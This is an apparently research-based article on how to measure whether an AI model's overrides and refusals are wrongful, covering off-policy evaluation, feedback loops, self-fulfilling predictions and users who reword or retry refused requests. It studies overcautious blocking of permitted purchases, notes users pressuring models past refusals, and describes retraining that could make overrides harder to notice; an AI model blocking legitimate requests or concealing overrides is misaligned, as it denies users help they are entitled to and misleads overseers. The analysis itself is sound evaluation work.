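The weight for the very high group is undefined, because it would be 1/0. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because for this group it is only imputation. If the model predicts 50% regret, the estimator adds 500 regrets, and there are no observed outcomes to correct that number. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (2026) proves that an estimator of this type converges on a policy's true value, but the proof applies only if overlap holds.

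### Why a fixed threshold defeats weighting

An assistant that overrides every request above a fixed threshold puts all its overrides in the very high group. The propensity of being let through is 1 below the threshold and 0 above it. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) distinguishes this from the usual problem of large weights. If the logging policy gives every action at least some minimum chance, the problem is variance, which more data reduce, but if the logging policy is deterministic, weighting cannot identify the answer at all. The policy under evaluation can be deterministic, according to *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026). For example, an analyst could evaluate "let everything through" from the log of an assistant that gave every request some chance of being let through.

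The failure is easy to miss because the calculation still produces a number. An overridden request contributes zero to the weighted sum, so a program that skips those requests never has to divide by zero. In the running example, the assistant lets through 950,000 purchases, each with a weight of 1, and users regret 19,000 of them. The weighted estimate of the regret rate is 19,000/1,000,000 = 1.9%, as if users would have regretted none of the 50,000 stopped purchases. If the analyst instead counts the purchases that users did not regret, the same formula gives 931,000/1,000,000 = 93.1%. That implies a regret rate of 6.9%, as if users would have regretted all 50,000. These two regret rates are the lower and upper bounds calculated earlier, and which one the analyst gets depends only on which purchases they count.

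Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that if the logging policy never takes some of the actions a new policy would take, weighting leaves out exactly the reward those actions would have contributed. When rewards are negative, this can make a bad policy look good. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the logging policy never takes the actions that make up 60% of the bad policy's choices, an algorithm may prefer the bad policy even with unlimited data, because each missing reward counts as 0, the best possible score.

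They consider three remedies, and each has a counterpart for overrides:

- Rule out actions that the log doesn't cover. The company could then evaluate stricter policies, but never one that lets through a purchase the assistant now stops.
- Extrapolate rewards to the uncovered actions. This is imputation again, and any error in the extrapolated values carries over into the estimate.
- Consider only policies that rarely take uncovered actions. A policy that let through 1,000 of the 50,000 stopped purchases would have an unknown outcome in only 0.1% of all cases.

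Sachdeva and colleagues found the last of these particularly effective in their experiments. Their goal was to find a policy that earns a good average reward, which an algorithm can often do without moving far from the data it has. The remedy is unsuitable for estimating how many of the existing overrides were wrong, because all of the evidence needed for that is in the area the remedy avoids.

Users' behaviour may provide some of the missing randomness. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, study systems that show people ranked lists of products or videos. In one example, the system always shows the same ranking out of six possible ones, so the usual weights for the other five are undefined. But people sometimes click on items low in the list. If a user has a 20% chance of clicking on a product under the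 old ranking and a 48% chance under the new one, the analyst can weight each purchase that follows such a click by 0.48/0.2 = 2.4. The estimate is unbiased if every product that people might click on under the new ranking had some chance of a click under the old one, and if the value of a purchase after a click doesn't depend on what else was in the list.

A hard block fails the first of these conditions because no user can get past it. A warning with a "buy anyway" button might satisfy it. But the people who click past a warning are probably surer of what they want than those who give up, so their regret rate would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

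Language models' responses are also somewhat random, which *RAW* relied on in its study of refusals. The chance that a model answers may be well above zero for ambiguous requests but is likely to be close to zero for plainly objectionable ones. A company could also add randomness deliberately, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) examines how much to add and where.

### Changes in the rule

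Even if an assistant's rule involves no chance, it may soon change. Companies adjust thresholds, retrain classifiers and release new models. For example, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in 2026. Each version of the rule is something like a different judge.

Versions of an AI system are more useful than judges in one respect. D'Amour points out that an AI system can be rerun on any old case that contains the inputs it uses, while a human decision-maker cannot. If the company raises our assistant's threshold so that it stops 40,000 purchases instead of 50,000, the company can run the old rule on the new log and list the 10,000 completed purchases that the old rule would have stopped. If users regretted 4,000 of them, the other 6,000 overrides would have been wrongful. The original log could not contain this kind of direct evidence.

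But this evidence covers only 10,000 purchases. The outcomes of the other 40,000 stay hidden under both rules, so the number of wrongful overrides under the old rule could be anything from 6,000 to 46,000. The 10,000 are also not a fair sample of the rest, because a company that relaxes a rule naturally starts with the cases it considers safest.

The company also has to assume that purchases under the new rule resemble those under the old one. They may differ if the rule changed just before Christmas, or if users learned what the assistant would stop and began asking for different things. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* lists this among the limitations of its method, which assumes that a policy's value stays constant over time. The paper notes that this assumption can fail if the population changes or if people respond differently after repeated exposure.

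Staggered launches reduce this problem, because two versions run at the same time. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that applies if chance determines which users get which version. In that case, the analyst can calculate the difference in the two versions' errors exactly, even though the total for each remains unknown. Suppose each version handles 1,000,000 attempted purchases:

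| | Stricter version | More lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Let through and regretted | 19,000 | 23,000 |
| Let through and not regretted | 931,000 | 937,000 |

Because of random assignment, both groups attempted about the same number of purchases they would have been glad to have made. The lenient version let through 6,000 more of these, so it must have made 6,000 fewer wrongful overrides, but it also missed 4,000 more overrides. If the two errors are equally bad, the lenient version is better by the equivalent of 2,000 wrongful overrides, but if a missed override is twice as bad, it is worse by the same amount. D'Amour recommends making such weights explicit, because the two errors often harm different people. In lending, bad loans hurt the lender, while wrongful rejections hurt applicants.

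This calculation works even if each version stops some purchases that the other would let through, so it avoids the problem in the liability example. But it only ranks the versions against each other, and both might be far too strict.

Rival assistants seem to offer more variety, since a purchase that one stops may go through on another. But users choose their assistants, and people who want fewer restrictions may choose the one that imposes fewer, so users aren't assigned to assistants the way courts assign cases to judges. The assistants also differ in many ways besides their override policies, and companies don't normally share their logs. A company might still use a rival assistant's disagreement to decide which of its own overrides to examine. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which an adviser proposes alternatives to what a decision-maker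 is doing. It leaves open whether general tests could reveal which of the two is better informed.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

A fixed threshold allows one useful comparison, called regression discontinuity, between outcomes just above it and outcomes just below it. If the threshold is 40%, the assistant stops a purchase that scores 40.1% and allows one that scores 39.9%, even though the two are nearly the same. The method assumes that everything else that affects the outcome changes smoothly with the score, so a sudden jump in outcomes at the threshold must be due to the override.

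The usual comparison works for an outcome that everyone has, such as satisfaction three months later. If users average 7.1 out of 10 just below the threshold and 7.0 just above it, the estimated effect of an override on borderline users is −0.1. But there is no regret to observe above the threshold, so the analyst uses purchases just below it to estimate what would have happened just above it.

Suppose that 2,000 purchases score between 39% and 40%, and users regret 700 of them, or 35%. Another 1,500 score between 40% and 41%, and the assistant stops them all. The company can reasonably infer that users would have regretted about 35% of these too, and that about 975 of the 1,500 overrides were therefore wrongful. That might persuade it to raise its threshold slightly.

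The inference fails if people can control which side of the threshold they land on. Users may learn that the assistant is less likely to stop a purchase if they say they have thought it over. Many purchases just below the threshold will then come from determined buyers who rephrased their requests, and these buyers may be more or less prone to regret than the people the assistant stopped.

Even if nobody does this, the estimate applies only near the threshold. The other 48,500 stopped purchases score above 41%, and the analyst could estimate how many of those were wrongly stopped only by assuming that the trend below the threshold continues well beyond it. Without that assumption, the total number of wrongful overrides could be anywhere from 975 to 49,475. The comparison provides the least information about the overrides the company is surest about, and a serious flaw in the high scores might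 not show up near the threshold.

### How large would the hidden difference have to be?

When past decisions don't vary enough to recover the missing outcomes, an analyst can still use sensitivity analysis to find how strong an assumption a conclusion requires. The usual approach to selective labels assumes that rejected loan applicants would have defaulted exactly as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded facts. In their sensitivity analysis, Rambachan and colleagues instead assume that the two rates differ by no more than a stated amount, and calculate the range of answers that follows. The amount can come from evidence such as whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans.

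They tried this on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored unobserved factors, the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated the "breakdown" level, which is how much unobserved factors would have to matter before the difference in accuracy between income groups could disappear. People who know the business can then judge whether unobserved factors could plausibly matter that much.

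Their framework assumes overlap, which a fixed threshold doesn't provide, but our assistant's owner can borrow the idea by starting from the borderline purchases, of which users regretted 35%. Assume that the regret rate for the 50,000 stopped purchases would have been at least this high, and higher by at most some gap:

| Largest gap allowed | Regret rate for stopped purchases | Wrongful overrides |
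|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 35% | 32,500 |
| 10 points | 35% to 45% | 27,500 to 32,500 |
| 15 points | 35% to 50% | 25,000 to 32,500 |
| 30 points | 35% to 65% | 17,500 to 32,500 |

Given the break-even point of 25,000 wrongful overrides, the policy does net harm if the gap is below 15 points and net good if it is above. A critic's claim of net harm is fragile because the stopped purchases have scores from 40% to 100%, and a score with any merit could easily produce a gap of 15 points. The company's claim of net good is also fragile, because no one can confirm from any record that the gap is more than 15 points. The analysis doesn't settle whether the policy works, but it narrows the dispute to the size of the gap.

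### Asking experts what would have happened

People who examine the overridden cases could provide that number. The most detailed test of this idea is in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, which concerns patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

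The study covers 2,497 adults treated at one centre between 2010 and 2022. The outcome is known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered and 342 did not. It is uncertain for the other 1,429, mostly because doctors limited treatment or because another condition, such as organ failure, intervened first. Between three and five experts read an anonymised summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven answers, ranging from no chance to more likely than not, and the researchers converted these into probabilities and averaged them.

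The researchers then trained models that relied on the experts' estimates to different degrees. The table shows three of them, which also differ in how heavily their training weighted patients known to have had poor outcomes. The ranking score is the same measure as in the ECG study, and guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

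| Model | Ranking score, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The models have nearly identical ranking scores. But the model trained only on known outcomes gave the uncertain patients fairly high chances of recovery, and its predictions for them differed from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points. A developer who tested only how well the models ranked patients with known outcomes would not have detected this. The strongly aligned model's predictions were much closer to the experts', but only because it predicted poor outcomes for nearly everyone, including many patients who recovered. Its Brier score is worse than that of a model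 that always predicts 50%.

The study shows that known outcomes can't determine how a model should handle the uncertain patients, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about them. If doctors are generally too pessimistic about certain patients, the experts may share the pessimism that led their colleagues to withdraw treatment, and there would be no survivors to reveal the error. In some cases, the experts also disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was above or below 1%, a level that can influence decisions about life support.

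How an analyst handles disagreement can matter a great deal. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares nine ways of filling in unknowable outcomes for cases at the European Court of Human Rights, where the Grand Chamber might have decided differently from the ordinary Chamber that heard the case. One method records a violation if at least one judge voted for it, and another records no violation if at least one judge voted against it, so the two methods give every split decision opposite labels. An earlier paper, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), examined such choices for cardiac arrest patients and found that models that perform similarly on known outcomes can make materially different predictions for the unknown ones.

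A company could ask reviewers to read a sample of the conversations that led to stopped purchases and estimate how likely each user would have been to regret buying. The reviewers would know less about each case than the doctors did, because much of what determines regret, such as how much money the user has or how long they have wanted the item, may never come up in the conversation.

The company could check its reviewers by mixing in purchases that the assistant let through, without telling them which were which, and comparing their estimates with what users later reported. Reviewers who did badly on these purchases would deserve little trust. A good result would be encouraging, but like the evidence for the score itself, it would cover only purchases that scored below the threshold.

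## What happens when an assistant learns from data its overrides have shaped?

Off-policy evaluation treats the override policy as fixed while an analyst studies its log. In practice, companies retrain their models on such logs, so an assistant's past overrides influence its future ones. An error can then persist or grow because the model learns only from requests it let through, because the override brings about the outcome the model predicted, or because users change what they ask for.

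### Retraining on requests the assistant let through

Suppose our shopping assistant's model wrongly rates second-hand cameras as risky purchases. The error can persist as follows:

1. The assistant stops every attempt to buy a second-hand camera.
2. The log therefore gains no outcomes for second-hand cameras.
3. The company retrains the model on the log, which contains nothing that contradicts the high score.
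4. The retrained model still scores cameras above the threshold, and the assistant goes on stopping them.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, proved that a policy trained this way can stay worse than it needs to be, even with unlimited data. Let g(X) be the probability that a user would be glad of a purchase with recorded facts X, and let π(X) be the probability that the assistant lets it through. Let c be the lowest probability of a good outcome that justifies letting a purchase through. The value of a policy is then

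E[π(X) × (g(X) − c)].

The best policy lets a purchase through whenever g(X) is at least c. If the assistant stops purchases with a regret risk above 40%, c is 0.6. If 70% of camera buyers would be glad, each camera purchase the assistant let through would add 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 to the policy's value. But the log contains no camera purchases, so a new model that keeps stopping them does as well on the log as one that lets them through, and training doesn't favour the better model.

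Retraining many times doesn't necessarily help. Kilbertus and colleagues consider a policy that starts out too strict. If each retraining has at most a 1% chance of producing a policy that lets through anything the previous one stopped, the policy still has at least a 90% chance of being suboptimal after ten retrainings. Some common algorithms rarely loosen a policy because they change a model only when it makes errors on its training data. If users were happy with every purchase the assistant let through, such an algorithm would find no errors to learn from, even if the assistant had stopped many good purchases.

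How much this matters depends on how strict the initial policy was. In a simulation with American credit scores, which ran from 300 to 820, a lender needed borrowers to repay at least 70% of its loans. It lent to everyone above some starting score and then trained a model on the repayments. When the starting score was 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, no matter how much data the lender collected. Some lower starting scores led to nearly optimal decisions, presumably because the model had seen enough defaults to extrapolate to people below the cut-off. A company with a fixed threshold can therefore still learn a good policy, but it has to rely on extrapolation.

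Overrides can also spread by chance. Suppose there are 100 kinds of purchase, each with a true regret rate of 30%, and the assistant should let all of them through. After 20 purchases of each kind, the company retrains its model, and the assistant then stops any kind that more than 40% of buyers regretted. By chance, about 11 of the 100 kinds will have had nine or more regrets, so the assistant stops them. The next retraining may add a few more kinds, but it can't clear any of the first 11, because the assistant has collected no new data about them.

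Retraining tends to correct the opposite mistake, a missed override, so the errors that accumulate are wrongful overrides. If another 100 kinds of purchase have a true regret rate of 50%, about 25 of them will look acceptable after 20 purchases. The assistant keeps allowing these, the regrets add up, and a later retraining catches most of the 25 kinds. The example assumes that the model judges each kind separately. A model that noticed similarities between kinds might start allowing some of the 11 again, but it might also start blocking others that resemble them. The added blocking is more likely if the company has recorded the stopped purchases as regrets.

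Kilbertus and colleagues propose a remedy they call an exploring policy, which gives every kind of case some chance of going through. The policy doesn't have to be random, since letting through every hundredth case would also work, but it requires the company to accept some outcomes it expects to be bad.

### Runaway feedback in policing

The best-known study of such feedback concerns predictive policing, in which software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two districts and one officer. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of all recorded crime. If the officer sees a crime there, it goes into the records, which makes another visit to the same district more likely.

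If both districts have the same crime rate, the city never learns this from its records. The share of patrols each district receives settles at a value that depends on chance and on the records the city started with. With one recorded crime in each district at the start, every possible split is equally likely. If the rates differ even slightly, the district with the higher rate eventually receives all the patrols. With rates of 10% and 11%, the officer ends up always visiting the 11% district, although a proportionate split would send only 52% of patrols there.

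Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with data from Oakland, California. One district had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, but estimates of drug use based on public health data suggested a much smaller gap, with 3.69 and 2.36 daily incidents. Splitting patrols in proportion to those estimates would have sent 61% to the first district, but the simulation converged on sending all of them there.

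Reports from the public reduce the problem because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. If these reports count as much as crimes that officers discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 11% district about 54% of patrols, close to the proportionate 52%. For the two Oakland districts, it gives about 66%, compared with the proportionate 61%. These figures assume that people report crime at the true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

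The correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If officers visit a district 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other district. In the model, patrols then converge on the true proportions. This is a form of inverse propensity weighting, so it works only if officers sometimes visit both districts, and it can't help an assistant with a fixed threshold.

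Researchers disagree about how closely real policing matches the model. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a patrol map made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic mix of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled inside the areas on the algorithm's maps, but those areas had so much more crime that arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third. Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol, a company that sells such software.

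Brantingham and colleagues also argue that most such systems learn from crimes the public reports, such as burglary, and not from arrests. Kristian Lum, whose simulation with William Isaac first showed the loop in Oakland, had already answered this objection in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, explaining that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. It probably matters more whether a crime enters the records without a patrol. Victims report burglaries, but a drug sale may have no victim to report it.

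The Los Angeles trial is good evidence that an algorithm doesn't have to skew arrests more than analysts do. It can't show whether arrests were already skewed under both, and it lasted less than a year in each division. Simulation results also don't always match the simple model. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which covers Baltimore, bias grew in most scenarios for all three systems tested, but not when changes in the pattern of crime moved police attention elsewhere.

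Errors in overrides are harder to notice than errors in patrols. When a patrol finds crime, the police look more closely at that district and learn a lot about it. But an assistant that finds a kind of purchase led to regret blocks such purchases, so it learns nothing more about them. Police also hear from burglary victims about crimes no patrol saw, and the assistant has no similar source of information.

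### Overrides that cause the outcome they predict

When an assistant stops a purchase, nobody can observe whether the user would have regretted it. Other overrides leave an outcome to observe for everyone, but they change that outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a prediction can then look better because acting on it hurt people.

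Their main example is hypothetical but uses realistic medical assumptions. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, to relieve symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts survival to six months from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The hospital now treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who would. The untreated patients die even sooner, and the model becomes better at separating short survivors from long survivors.

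The AUC (area under the curve), the ranking score from the ECG study, measures separation. Here it is the chance that a random person with a good outcome had a better prediction than a random person with a bad one, with ties counting as half. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on its predictions, and *harmful* if some group then has worse outcomes on average than under the old policy.

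Their main theorem states that a model can be both. It covers the simple case of two groups of patients and assumes three things:

- the old policy treated everyone or no one;
- the new policy treats one group and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Suppose the old policy treated everyone, treatment helps both groups, and the new policy keeps it only for the group with better predicted outcomes. The other group's outcomes get worse, so the gap between the groups widens and the AUC rises. This happens regardless of how accurate the model was on past data.

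An assistant could do the same thing. Suppose it helps people with programming projects, and a good outcome is a finished project. It has two groups of 1,000 users. When everyone gets full help, 80% of the first group and 50% of the second finish, and the model predicts these rates correctly. The company then sends the second group's requests to a weaker model, perhaps to save money on projects it expects to fail, and that group's completion rate falls to 35%.

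Before the change, 1,300 users finished and 700 did not. The first group contained 800 of the 1,300 who finished, and the second contained 500 of the 700 who did not. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of these two shares:

(800/1,300 + 500/700) / 2 ≈ (0.615 + 0.714) / 2 ≈ 0.66.

After the change, 1,150 users finish and 850 do not, so the AUC is

(800/1,150 + 650/850) / 2 ≈ (0.696 + 0.765) / 2 ≈ 0.73.

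A company that watched only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved, even though 150 fewer people had finished their projects. The table also includes a version where the override works because the weaker model's simpler answers suit these users better.

| Policy | First group | Second group | Users who finish | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help for everyone | 80% | 50% | 1,300 | 0.66 |
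| Override that harms the second group | 80% | 35% | 1,150 | 0.73 |
| Override that helps the second group | 80% | 65% | 1,450 | 0.59 |

The helpful override makes the model look less accurate, because the people it predicted would fail no longer do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital might withdraw a beneficial policy for this reason. Predictions may also have come to look less accurate in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, described by Liu and colleagues, in which advice guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. As such a programme helps more students graduate, more of its warnings will look like mistakes.

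An evaluator can interpret a rise or fall in AUC only if they know what the old policy was. If the old policy had given full help to nobody and the new one extended it to the first group, a rise in AUC would be a good sign. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, harmful self-fulfilling policies appeared across a range of ordinary treatment effects, even when the treatment did not work much better for one group than for the other. Some of these policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

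Checking calibration is a better way to detect the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, half of the people to whom it gives a 50% chance have a good outcome. In the programming example, the model predicts 50% for the second group but only 35% finish, so its calibration has failed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start to act on it, acting on it made no meaningful difference.

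If a model is well calibrated both before and after the change, each group's prediction equals both its old success rate and its new one, so the two rates are equal. Either the group's treatment stayed the same, or it changed but made no difference on average, though some members may have gained while others lost. If a company reports that its model was well calibrated both before and after launch, it is therefore also reporting that its overrides made no average difference to the outcome it measured.

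Retraining can remove this warning sign. If the company retrains on the new data, the model will predict 35% for the second group. That prediction is now correct, and the assistant still withholds full help because 35% is even lower than 50%. Further retraining gives the same model, with good calibration and an AUC of 0.73. Nothing in the new data shows that half of these users would finish with full help.

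Researchers call the general situation *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes it is trying to predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020 and studied when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. Retraining does settle in the programming example, but the resulting model is accurate about conditions that its own overrides made worse.

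The shopping assistant could have the same problem if the company had its model predict satisfaction instead of regret. Suppose the model predicts that a user will be dissatisfied, the assistant stops the purchase, and the user is dissatisfied because they didn't get what they wanted. The prediction will look correct in the company's records.

### Users who change what they ask for

People learn what an assistant will refuse. Some stop asking, some reword their requests, and some move to another assistant. All three can reduce the override rate even if the model hasn't changed.

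Suppose our shopping assistant's users want the same million purchases next year, including the 50,000 it would stop. This time, users don't bother to ask for 20,000 of those 50,000. They reword their requests for another 10,000 and get them through, and the assistant stops the remaining 20,000. The log now contains 980,000 attempts, including 20,000 that were stopped, so the override rate has fallen from 5% to about 2%. The company could report that it had made its assistant much less restrictive.

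The company also knows less than before, although its bounds on the overall regret rate look narrower. The bounds were five percentage points wide because 5% of outcomes were missing, and the new log makes them look only two points wide. Their true width is four points, because 40,000 of the million purchases that users wanted still have no outcome. The company can't calculate that width because its log includes overridden requests but not the half of those 40,000 purchases that users had given up requesting.

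Rewording a request can give the assistant useful information. If a user adds that the expensive camera is for work, the assistant may make a better decision. But the log doesn't distinguish these users from those who have simply found a phrase that gets the request through. If many people adopt the phrase, it stops being informative, and the model has to learn this from new cases of regret.

*RAW* provides the best evidence on what people do immediately after a refusal. It could precisely estimate how a refusal affects the chance that a user sends another message for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal lowered that chance by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and in the other six the effect was not distinguishable from zero. For GPT-4, the drop shrank from 17 points in the March 2023 version to 10 points in the January 2024 version.

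Among the non-empty messages from users who continued after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into answering. Such tactics made up only 6.5% of the messages that followed an answer. Part of that difference probably existed before the refusals, because people whose requests a model refuses are not typical users. But if refusals provoke some of this behavior, they create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The assistant treats a request as suspicious, the user tries to get around the refusal, and a company that retrains on the conversation is then using data that links the request to suspicious behavior.

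Users who persist after a refusal often get the content. In the data for GPT-3.5, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it frequently produced what it had just refused. Counting refusals would record the first reply as an override even when the user got the content one message later.

Other users try again in a new conversation or another product, where the retry is harder to connect to the refusal. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) traced how people revise requests for stories in a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When a request could be matched to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94% of the time. The study covered revisions in general, not just those that follow refusals, but the figure suggests that an analysis of single conversations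 will miss many retries. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, switched to Google's Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Other participants came to accept the refusal as a machine trying to be safe.

Continued use doesn't show that an assistant is working well either. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study in which people judged their own conversations with language models, users reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and in 12% of those without. Failed conversations averaged about six user messages, twice as many as successful ones. A company that measures engagement by counting messages could therefore mistake struggling users for satisfied ones.

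Some people might leave because they find refusals unsatisfying. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusals helped when they were rare but not when they were frequent. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, but a company that retrains on satisfaction may similarly reduce its overrides because people dislike them, whether or not the overrides were mistaken.

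In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), outright refusals also drew the most negative reactions, while partial compliance, in which the model partly answers the request, drew the least negative. Retraining on users' reactions could therefore push an assistant from open refusals towards partial answers. It would refuse less often, but users would find it harder to tell that an override had happened.

This evidence is weakest on the most important question, which requests people stop making over time, because none of these studies follows the same people for months. *RAW* covers models from 2023 to 2025 on platforms that attract enthusiasts, and it measures only whether a user sends the next message. The experiments measure ratings. The closest figure comes from a 2020 study of a banking chatbot, cited in *RAW*, where a single failure to make progress came before about 45% of long-term abandonments.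 Those failures were mostly misunderstandings and similar breakdowns, not overrides, and some of the users might have left anyway.

### When monitoring and retraining do correct errors

Continually monitoring models and retraining them when they go wrong works well for missed overrides, because their outcomes are in the log. It can also work for wrongful overrides if the company learns the outcome regardless of the decision. A hospital, for example, can diagnose sepsis whether or not its software raises an alert. If the policy leaves some chance of letting each kind of request through, the company can weight the results as Ensign and colleagues do. If the company changes its threshold for an unrelated reason, such as a public scandal, it may also see outcomes that the old threshold hid.

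When overrides change outcomes instead of hiding them, the company has to check the outcomes as well as the accuracy of its predictions. In the programming example, it would have to notice that the second group's success rate had fallen from 50% to 35% and ask why before it retrained. Such checks are less common than one might expect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that guidance from American and European medical regulators on monitoring AI after launch concentrates on predictive performance.

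Comparing success rates before and after a change is still weak evidence, because something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the second group may have attempted harder projects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial in which doctors are randomly given access to the model. The assistant's owner could similarly choose at random which users the override policy applies to, and compare how many in each group finish their projects.

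To detect changes in what users ask for, a company needs records of people as well as requests. If it has user accounts, it could check whether users its assistant has overridden return less often than similar users it hasn't, or are more likely to stop attempting certain purchases. This would reveal some of the requests that have disappeared from the log, but not whether losing them was good or bad. A user who no longer tries to buy cameras may have given up on the assistant and bought one elsewhere, or may no longer want one.

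## Does data from millions of users make up for the missing cases?

A human financial adviser might talk a few dozen clients a year out of a bad purchase and later hear from only some of them how things went. An assistant with millions of users handles more such cases in a day than the adviser does in a career, and it logs them all in the same format. Over so many cases, chance errors that might mislead the adviser largely average out, and harms too rare for one adviser to notice occur often enough to count. In some respects, then, an assistant's override policy is easier to check than an adviser's judgement.

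Statistical theory gives this argument some support. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) compares a survey of 1% of a population, with a 60% response rate, to self-reported administrative records that cover 80% of it. The survey is the better source only if the link between being recorded and the outcome is more than about 26 times stronger in the administrative records. Our invented shopping assistant's log covers even more, with outcomes for 95% of attempted purchases. But the other 5% are missing because the assistant predicted that users would regret them, which makes the link unusually strong.

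### How quality and quantity trade off

Meng derived an exact formula for the error that results. Let Y be the outcome of a case, and let R = 1 if the data include that outcome and R = 0 if they don't. Let f be the share of cases recorded, σ the standard deviation of Y across all cases, and ρ the correlation between R and Y. Then

average of recorded outcomes − average of all outcomes = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

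The formula follows from the definition of covariance. The average recorded outcome is E[RY]/f, so it differs from E[Y] by (E[RY] − f × E[Y])/f, which is the covariance of R and Y divided by f. The covariance is the correlation between R and Y multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula.

Because this is only algebra, it holds for any dataset whose recorded values are accurate. The first factor, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures the quality of the data. The second measures the quantity, and the third measures how much the outcome varies. The number of recorded cases enters only through the share f. Large random samples are reliable because random sampling keeps ρ down to about 1/√N in a population of N people. Other ways of collecting data seldom keep it that small.

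The formula also gives an effective sample size, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error:

effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²).

*Effective sample size* also has an older meaning. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that this usual version allows for the extra variance from weighting some cases more than others, but not for selection bias. A company could therefore report an effective sample size that is very large in the older sense but tiny in Meng's.

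Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. By a rough estimate, the polls in the last weeks before the election added up to about 2,300,000 responses, or 1% of eligible voters. Using a large survey that could be compared with the actual result, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Trump's supporters. In a tied race, that would mean that about 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered the polls, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Trump would then get 47.5% of the responses with 50% of the voters. With that ρ, the 2,300,000 responses were only about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Their margin of error was about 5 percentage points, rather than the 0.06 points that the sample size alone would suggest. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because collecting more biased data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

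*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's method to a 2024 survey of 60,000 Americans and found that Trump voters were again underrepresented. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were only as informative as a random sample of 19, and the 88 in Wyoming were as informative as a random sample of 17. The survey had reached a similar share of voters in each state, so Texas's much larger sample made its estimate hardly more accurate than Wyoming's.

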